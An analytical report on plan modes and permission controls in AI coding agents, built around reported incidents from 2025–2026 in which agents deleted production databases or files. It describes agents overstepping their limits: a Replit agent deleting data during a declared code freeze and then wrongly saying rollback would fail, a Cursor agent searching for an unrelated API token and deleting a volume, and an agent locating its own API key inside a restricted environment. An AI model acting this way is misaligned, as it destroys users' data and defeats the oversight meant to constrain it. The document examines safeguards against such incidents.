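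*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared planning far ahead with planning one step at a time, on tasks that consist of looking up and processing data. Agents that planned the whole sequence of tool calls, and replanned only when needed, were as accurate as step-by-step agents and used fewer tokens. These tasks were well defined, though, and the steps of a data query are much easier to foresee than those of a bug fix.

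Elaborate prompting is easier to reject because of the tokens it uses. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the heavier strategies they tested, such as exploring a tree of possible plans, used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request, with no clear gain. Asking for a plan first raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points for some models, but none of the gains were statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The choice of model mattered more than the prompting strategy or the agent's architecture.

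### Code written for last year's model

A harness that makes up for a model's weakness can reduce performance once the weakness is gone. In Oota and colleagues' WebArena tests, for example, enforcing a fixed plan lowered the performance of DeepSeek, the strongest model tested, but made little difference to the two weaker ones.

Amp has made this a policy. In its introduction for new users, it promises "no legacy features". Amp says some features made sense when models "needed more babysitting" and that it removes features once they tie users to old ways of working. For instance, it no longer restores files when a user edits an earlier message, because it expects the model to undo its own changes.

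Amp's record also shows how uncertain such judgements are. In May 2026 it decided that new messages should wait in a queue until the agent was idle, because this better suited "the models of today and tomorrow". By 8 September, according to its changelog, messages reached the agent sooner again. In November it added a model selector, which it had earlier said it didn't have. Amp may therefore bring back a feature that it has dropped.

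The argument from obsolescence also covers only one of a plan's two purposes. A better model may need fewer reminders to run the tests, but it still won't have facts that nobody has given it, such as that a colleague is giving a demo on staging or that the developer meant her local copy. Plan approval lets her supply those facts and refuse anything she doesn't want, and both remain necessary as models improve.

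### A mode is one more thing to operate

Ronacher questions the need to switch the interface into a different state when he could just ask the model to plan with him. He concluded that a user could reproduce most of Claude Code's plan mode with a short prompt, except for the approval screen at the end. In limited testing, he also noticed little difference in how the agent used its tools inside and outside the mode. He instead has the agent ask him questions, answers them in a text editor, and revises a Markdown file with the agent until he is reasonably happy with it.

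Zechner complains that planning in Claude Code meant approving a lot of commands just to let the agent explore. Auto mode has since removed much of that burden.

The user also has to decide whether a task needs a plan before knowing what the task involves. xAI's *Plan Mode* page recommends the mode for unclear requirements and high-impact restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes and renames. That is good advice for renaming a variable, but a developer who followed it when renaming `cust_id` would skip the review of a plan whose last step changes a shared database.

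Plan modes are still common. Replit and Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes also have one. Kipruto and colleagues say a distinct planning stage has the advantage of letting Gemini CLI use a stronger model for planning. They also explain how to switch the mode off.

In May 2026, two months after enabling plan mode for all Gemini CLI users, Google announced that it was replacing the tool with Antigravity CLI for many of them. Free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers would lose access to Gemini CLI on 18 June (Google, *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI*). Organisations with Gemini Code Assist licences and customers with paid API keys kept access (Virtualization Review, *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands*, 2026).

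Antigravity CLI, the replacement for Gemini CLI, seems to give plan mode less prominence. In *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user who had to migrate reports that the new tool has no way to select planning, building or automatic acceptance of edits. In another thread, *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?*, users of the Antigravity editor say that the plan button has gone and that asking for a plan in words doesn't always work. One found that the agent sometimes wrote a plan without being asked, and wanted to stop this because the prompts already contained a plan. These are a few users' impressions, and they may have overlooked a setting, but they describe a real drawback of letting the model decide whether to plan, which is that users can't count on getting a plan or on avoiding one.

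### The planner goes, the plan stays

Ronacher reported in December 2025 that Amp was removing its plan mode. Amp's changelog has no separate entry for the removal, but it shows how Amp handled planning afterwards. In January 2026, two weeks after the to-do list was removed, Amp introduced a "deep" mode that "thinks for longer, plans more, and needs you less". In July it replaced its modes with four levels of effort, which lasted until November. Amp's *The Dial* recommends the highest level for migrations and other work where the model finds out what it has to decide as it goes. So for a task like the column rename, Amp's approach was to use a stronger model, with a second model available for advice. Amp still offered a separate reviewer after it dropped the separate planner.

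Developers still use written plans without a separate planner. In an example from Amp's documentation, the user tells the agent to implement the plan from an earlier conversation, and since November 2026 users, their teammates and the agent have been able to edit documents together. Zechner rules out a built-in plan mode for pi, but he suggests keeping a `PLAN.md` file with the goal, the approach and the current step. The file can go into version control and be used in several sessions, unlike a plan that exists only within one session.

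*Make Plans Versioned Artifacts*, a practitioner's guide, recommends keeping the plan in a file when the work spans several sessions, carries real risk or needs human review first, or when the plan will guide several agents. It advises against a plan file for an obvious one-step edit. Even products with a plan mode are moving towards keeping plans as ordinary documents. In Cursor, a plan opens as an editable file that the user can save to the project for the team, according to its *Plan Mode* page.

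The planner therefore seems to be disappearing as a component, while the plan remains as a document for people to read. A document is easier to correct, share and keep than a plan shown on an approval screen, but the harness can start work before anyone reads it. Ronacher's method works because he doesn't tell the agent to start until he is satisfied with the plan, and a less patient user would not have that protection.

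### Nothing to approve

If the plan exists only in the model's reasoning, the user has nothing to approve, because the reasoning changes after every tool result and the next action follows immediately. The reasoning the user can read may also be incomplete or misleading. Zechner notes that the reasoning Anthropic and OpenAI return doesn't represent what is happening inside their systems, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

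The agents that dropped plan modes also run without permission prompts by default. Pi never had them. Zechner calls the safeguards in other agents mostly "security theater", since an agent that can write and run code can get around them, and he tells worried users to run pi in a container. Amp stopped asking for permission by default in May 2026. Its developers argue that models now write throwaway scripts and chain commands, so checking a command's text for strings like `rm -rf` gives a false sense of security.

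They have a point about the prompts, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught. But a developer using either agent's default settings has no checkpoint between her request and the staging migration unless she creates one. A container would protect her own files, but not staging if the database password was inside the container.

Both agents let her add a checkpoint. She can start Pi with only its reading and searching tools, so it can't change anything while it explores, although Zechner predicts that users won't enjoy this. An Amp plugin can intercept each tool call and ask her to confirm it. For the rename, that plugin would have to recognise a connection to staging inside whatever script the model had just written, and Amp's developers consider that kind of check nearly impossible. It would be simpler to keep the staging password out of the agent's environment until she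 has read the migration script and seen the tests pass.

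## Destructive incidents and what plan approval would have changed

Between July 2025 and September 2026, several developers reported that coding agents had deleted their production databases or files they still needed. After one of the first incidents, the vendor promised a planning mode. To judge whether an approved plan would have prevented the damage, it helps to ask the same four questions about each case:

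1. Was the destructive act part of a plan, or did the agent improvise it after hitting an obstacle?
2. Would a reviewer have recognised the danger from the plan's wording?
3. Did anything hold the agent to its plan?
4. Would a narrower credential, a sandbox, a confirmation at the API or a separate backup have been enough?

Most of these accounts come from the person who lost the data, and parts of them come only from the agent's explanation afterwards. Such explanations, which the press often calls confessions, are weak evidence. The model generates them from the text of the session when someone questions it, often angrily. An explanation can be right about which command ran, because the command is in that text, but the reason it gives for choosing the command may be invented.

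### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted data from his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant it shouldn't have changed anything. It then told him that a rollback wouldn't work. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the agent was wrong.

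In messages that Lemkin published, the agent's explanation for the deletion was panic over empty query results. If that is accurate, the agent improvised the deletion, but its explanation is the only evidence for this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a "planning-only" mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code. That mode could have prevented this deletion, because it can withhold the tools that change code or data, whereas Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction to the model. But planning mode protects the database only while the user stays in that mode. If Lemkin had later lifted the freeze and approved a plan for a new page, the agent could have reached the production data again. Separate databases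 would protect the data both during planning and after a plan is approved.

### PocketOS: two accounts of one API call

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database. Founder Jer Crane gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

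The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that the hosting company Railway attaches to a service. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway's API one request with `volumeDelete` and a volume ID, which removed the production data and the backups Railway kept on the same volume, in what Crane says was nine seconds.

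Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the command, the token's broad access and the immediate deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could undo a mistake, but the API call the agent used had no such delay. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

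The agent's reasons are less certain. In the explanation that Crane published, it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether the environments shared the volume. It also claimed to have broken a rule against destructive commands. But the rule it quoted covers Git commands such as a force-push, not calls to Railway's API, so the agent apparently admitted fault without reading the rule closely.

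#### What had the agent been told to do?

Crane doesn't publish the original instruction. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a "routine infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". It attributes this account to Crane, but neither phrase appears in his post. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment.

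Crane's version is better supported, since he was there and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database. However, Crane has an interest in blaming his suppliers, and Abdelwahab may be relying on Crane's post. The difference matters for plan approval because, if the instruction was to clean up unused resources, a plan would probably have listed the resources to delete, and a reviewer could have asked what they were.

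#### Did PocketOS get its data back?

Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup and help his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware quotes a post by Crane about the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) also cites Crane and Railway as sources for the restoration.

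By contrast, Techzine reports that data from recent months couldn't be fully recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes the recovery but says a three-month gap remains. That gap matches the one in Crane's first post, written before Railway recovered the data, so both outlets may have repeated it from there. Full recovery is more likely, but Railway is the only source for the claim that nothing is missing.

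### The plan a reviewer would probably have approved

Suppose the routine task was to deploy a small change to staging. The agent might have proposed this plan:

1. Read the staging configuration and the code that the change affects.
2. Make the change and run the tests locally.
3. Deploy the new version to staging.
4. Check that the application starts and connects to its database.
5. If a check fails, find the cause and fix it.

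This is a reconstruction, but most developers would approve a plan like it. It mentions only staging, and it ends with a check. Here is how the agent's reported actions compare with it:

| What the agent did | Its place in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hit a credential mismatch | A failed check at step 4 |
| Looked for an API token in unrelated files | None |
| Used a token meant for managing domains | None |
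| Deleted a volume | None, unless "fix it" in step 5 covers any fix |

The deletion isn't in the plan because the agent hadn't yet run into the problem that prompted it, so even a more careful reviewer couldn't have caught it. She might have objected to the open-ended wording of step 5, but nearly every plan needs some way to handle failures.

Approval wouldn't have held the agent to those five steps either, because approving a plan in the usual plan mode unlocks tools rather than particular actions. A strict executor could have blocked the deletion by giving each step only the tools it needed. But if the deployment step included a general shell and the token was still readable, the agent could have sent the same request from that shell.

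Sending the changed plan back for approval would have given the reviewer a better chance of catching the mistake. After the mismatch, the agent might have proposed, "Delete the staging volume and create a new one," and the word "delete" would have caught her attention. But deleting a staging volume can be reasonable, and if the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, its new plan would have repeated the mistake. She would have had to look up the volume ID to catch it.

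A prompt to approve the single command would have shown her `volumeDelete`, which is more alarming than anything in the original plan. She might still have approved it, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands.

#### Was Cursor already in plan mode?

On Hacker News, one commenter quoted a post attributed to Crane saying that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and "Was on plan mode in cursor". Another commenter thought Crane was lying or exaggerating. In his long account, Crane criticises Cursor's plan mode for failing other users but doesn't say that his own agent was in plan mode. It would be strange for him to leave out the same failure if it had happened to him.

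Still, the claim could be true. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*, someone replied that the problem is a known issue the team is tracking. They suggested adding a rule file and starting a fresh chat after returning to plan mode, because a long earlier conversation makes the model more likely to start acting. Neither step would be needed if the harness reliably blocked changes in plan mode.

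Another thread, *I can't believe this bug is back again*, describes a session in which Cursor rejected a switch out of plan mode and then told the model it was in agent mode. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, says the likely cause was a race between the rejection and the mode update. In *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025), a user reports that an agent asked to deal with hung processes deleted files and damaged a Git repository, mostly while in plan mode. The user had the agent write most of that report, so it calls for the same caution as Crane's confession.

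If PocketOS's agent was in plan mode, the deletion happened before anyone had approved anything. In that case, a properly enforced plan mode would have blocked it at least until the developer clicked "approve".

### What would have stopped the PocketOS deletion

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab says Railway offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but admits the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. PocketOS had a token for the whole account.

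A token limited to staging would have protected a separate production volume. But the token was for managing domains, and it needed production access if those included production domains. Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token that could change domains but not delete volumes. Staging and production may also have shared the volume, as one Hacker News commenter concluded from the agent's explanation, in which case even a staging token might have been able to delete it. So a narrower token would have reliably protected the volume only if it didn't allow deletion.

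Keeping the token away from the agent would have worked regardless of the token's scope. PocketOS could have run the agent in a container that held only the staging files and credentials, though such a container has to be set up carefully. Another Hacker News commenter ran Claude Code in a restricted environment and asked it to find its own API key. It found the key within a couple of minutes, in a settings folder that he had left readable because he thought the program needed it.

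Crane wants destructive API calls to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. An ordinary "Are you sure?" prompt would achieve little, because an agent that sends a delete request can just as easily send the confirmation. A text message to a person's phone is a barrier, provided the agent can't read it and the person doesn't approve such requests out of habit.

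Railway chose to delay deletion, and its API now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its dashboard does. According to an automated support reply from August in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), nobody could shorten that period, even for a user who wanted the volume gone. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. A delay also doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger in advance.

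PocketOS eventually recovered from offsite backups that Railway keeps for disasters such as a data centre fire. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy with another company, it could have restored its own service that weekend.

Railway already had something close to plan approval. Its dashboard collects changes, including the removal of a database, and shows the user the differences before applying them. The agent's request went straight to the API and skipped that review. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice and that enforcement belongs in the API and its tokens.

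### When a harmless-looking step is the dangerous one

At PocketOS, a plan probably would not have mentioned the destructive action. In other incidents the plan might well have included it, but in wording that would not have worried a reviewer.

#### A comparison that emptied the database

In late July 2026, a developer was using Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security site, retells the developer's Reddit post. The agent had direct access to the production database, hosted on Supabase, and permission to fix problems with its structure.

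The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needed a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which Prisma could replay the project's migrations, but the agent gave it the address of the production database. Prisma wiped that database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and nearly 130 records of software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

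The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was at fault. The developer restored much of the data from backups and other sources, but rebuilding the site took unplanned work. Prisma's makers have documented its behaviour, but the other details come from the developer's account.

A plan might have described this step as "Compare the production database with the migrations." Antipov recommends a plan and a dry run before dangerous commands, but a careful developer might request such a comparison before a migration. The danger was in one argument of the command. A plan mode might even have allowed the command as harmless exploration, if its permission check was based on the command's usual purpose.

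Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, says that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and that its documentation can only warn users not to enter the address of a real database. Madden is promoting the new Prisma 8, but this part of his account is more credible because he is blaming his own company's earlier design.

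He also cites a case in which an agent dropped 87 tables in response to a request about one field. A settings file pointed to production, and the tool didn't check.

Prisma 8 plans a migration by comparing two versions of the desired structure, without connecting to any database or using a shadow database. It labels each operation in the plan as additive, widening, data or destructive. If an agent tries to update a development database in a way that would lose data, Prisma blocks the update and lists the destructive operations. Approval covers only the operations on that list.

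A plan like this is much easier to review than one a language model writes in prose, because the program derives it from the actual change. For the column rename, the plan could show whether the migration would drop `cust_id`. But as Madden acknowledges, no tool can stop an agent that holds the database password from connecting directly and running something else. A read-only database account would have prevented the July wipe with either version of Prisma.

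#### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, another developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* took the figures from a Reddit post its author has since deleted. The deletion rate, about 468 files a second, was too fast for anyone watching the screen to interrupt in time to save much.

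According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data. Most of the work went well, but the agent deleted live files while rebuilding a testing environment. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders, and the agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git database so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history, and there was no remote backup.

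A plan would probably have included "Delete the old testing environment and rebuild it." A reviewer would expect that deletion, and the name suggests that nothing in the folder matters. A cautious reviewer might have asked for a backup first, which would have saved the files even though she hadn't noticed the junctions. Plan approval could therefore have helped, but only through a general habit of backing things up.

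A remote copy of the repository would have saved everything the developer had committed and uploaded. A sandbox that contained the test folder but not the live files would have prevented the deletion. The local Git history, like PocketOS's snapshots, was useless as a backup because it was stored in the same place as the files.

#### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Two incidents from 2025 are similar. In July, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI to move the contents of a folder into a new one. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. Windows can treat moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist as renaming the file, and Gupta concluded that each file had overwritten the one before. This explanation rests on his account and the agent's output.

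The agent was trying to follow a reasonable plan, which was to create a folder and move the files into it. Execution failed because nothing checked that the folder existed before the move began. A one-line check would have been more useful than plan approval, and a copy of the files would have made the mistake harmless.

Late in 2025, a developer using Google's Antigravity editor reported on Reddit that its agent had wiped his D: drive when he wanted to clear a project's cache. According to the agent's reading of the logs, it had run the delete command on the root of the drive instead of the project folder. He was using a setting that ran commands without asking. Google told reporters that it was investigating.

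A reviewer would have approved the plan step "Clear the project cache", because the error was in the command's path. She might have spotted it if she had been asked to approve the command itself. A sandbox that let the agent write only to the project folder would have blocked the command whether or not anyone read it.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

The Kiro case is the one where a plan would probably have shown the danger. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon Web Services cost-analysis tool had been down for 13 hours the previous December. Its unnamed sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

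Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It said the cause was user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and that an AI tool was involved only by coincidence. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's regions in mainland China. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the company had since introduced measures including mandatory peer review for production access.

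These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. If the newspaper's version is right, the agent chose the destructive act as its solution and could have stated it before doing anything. An engineer who read "Delete and recreate the production environment" in a plan would very likely have objected. Amazon's version suggests a different remedy, narrower permissions, which would have stopped the agent even if the engineer had approved the plan without reading it. Mandatory peer review is also a form of approval, so Amazon evidently sees some value in having a second person look.

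### Verdicts

These verdicts assume an ordinary plan mode, in which someone reads the plan once and approval then lets the agent act.

| Incident | Would plan approval have prevented it? | Control that would have worked | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Possibly, if an enforced planning mode had replaced the verbal freeze | Separate development and production databases | User; vendor confirms the deletion |
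| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Not prevented | A check that the new folder existed, or a copy of the files | User's reconstruction |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Not prevented | A sandbox limited to the project folder | User, and the agent's reading of the logs |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Prevented, if the Financial Times's account is right | Narrower permissions | Unnamed sources; Amazon disputes the cause |
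| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not prevented, if Crane's account of the task is right | Delayed deletion at the API, or a token the agent couldn't read | User and hosting company; motive from the agent |
| Prisma shadow database, July 2026 | Not prevented | A read-only account or a separate test database | User; toolmaker explains the mechanism |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Possibly, if the reviewer had asked for a backup | A sandbox without the live files; a remote backup would have limited the loss | User's deleted post |

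Some of the controls in the table have drawbacks. A read-only account can't apply a migration, and somebody has to maintain the separate database. But these controls don't depend on a reviewer's attention or on the agent's description of what it is about to do. For the column rename, the developer could keep a backup of staging that the agent's account can't delete.

Seven reported incidents aren't a representative sample. They became news because somebody lost data and said so publicly, and often because the agent had written a dramatic apology that could be quoted. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page draws its PocketOS entry from such reporting. Companies that lose data may prefer to keep quiet, and many smaller losses probably go unreported.

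The selection of incidents also biases the table against plan approval. When a reviewer notices a dangerous step and removes it, there is no incident to report. If reviewers caught 95 of every 100 destructive plans, the news would contain only the five they missed, along with accidents like PocketOS's that were never in a plan. The table therefore can't show how often plan approval prevents damage. In Anthropic's figures for flagged sessions, serious unrequested actions were more common under manual approval than in auto mode, but those figures can't show it either, because they compare ways of approving actions rather than plans.
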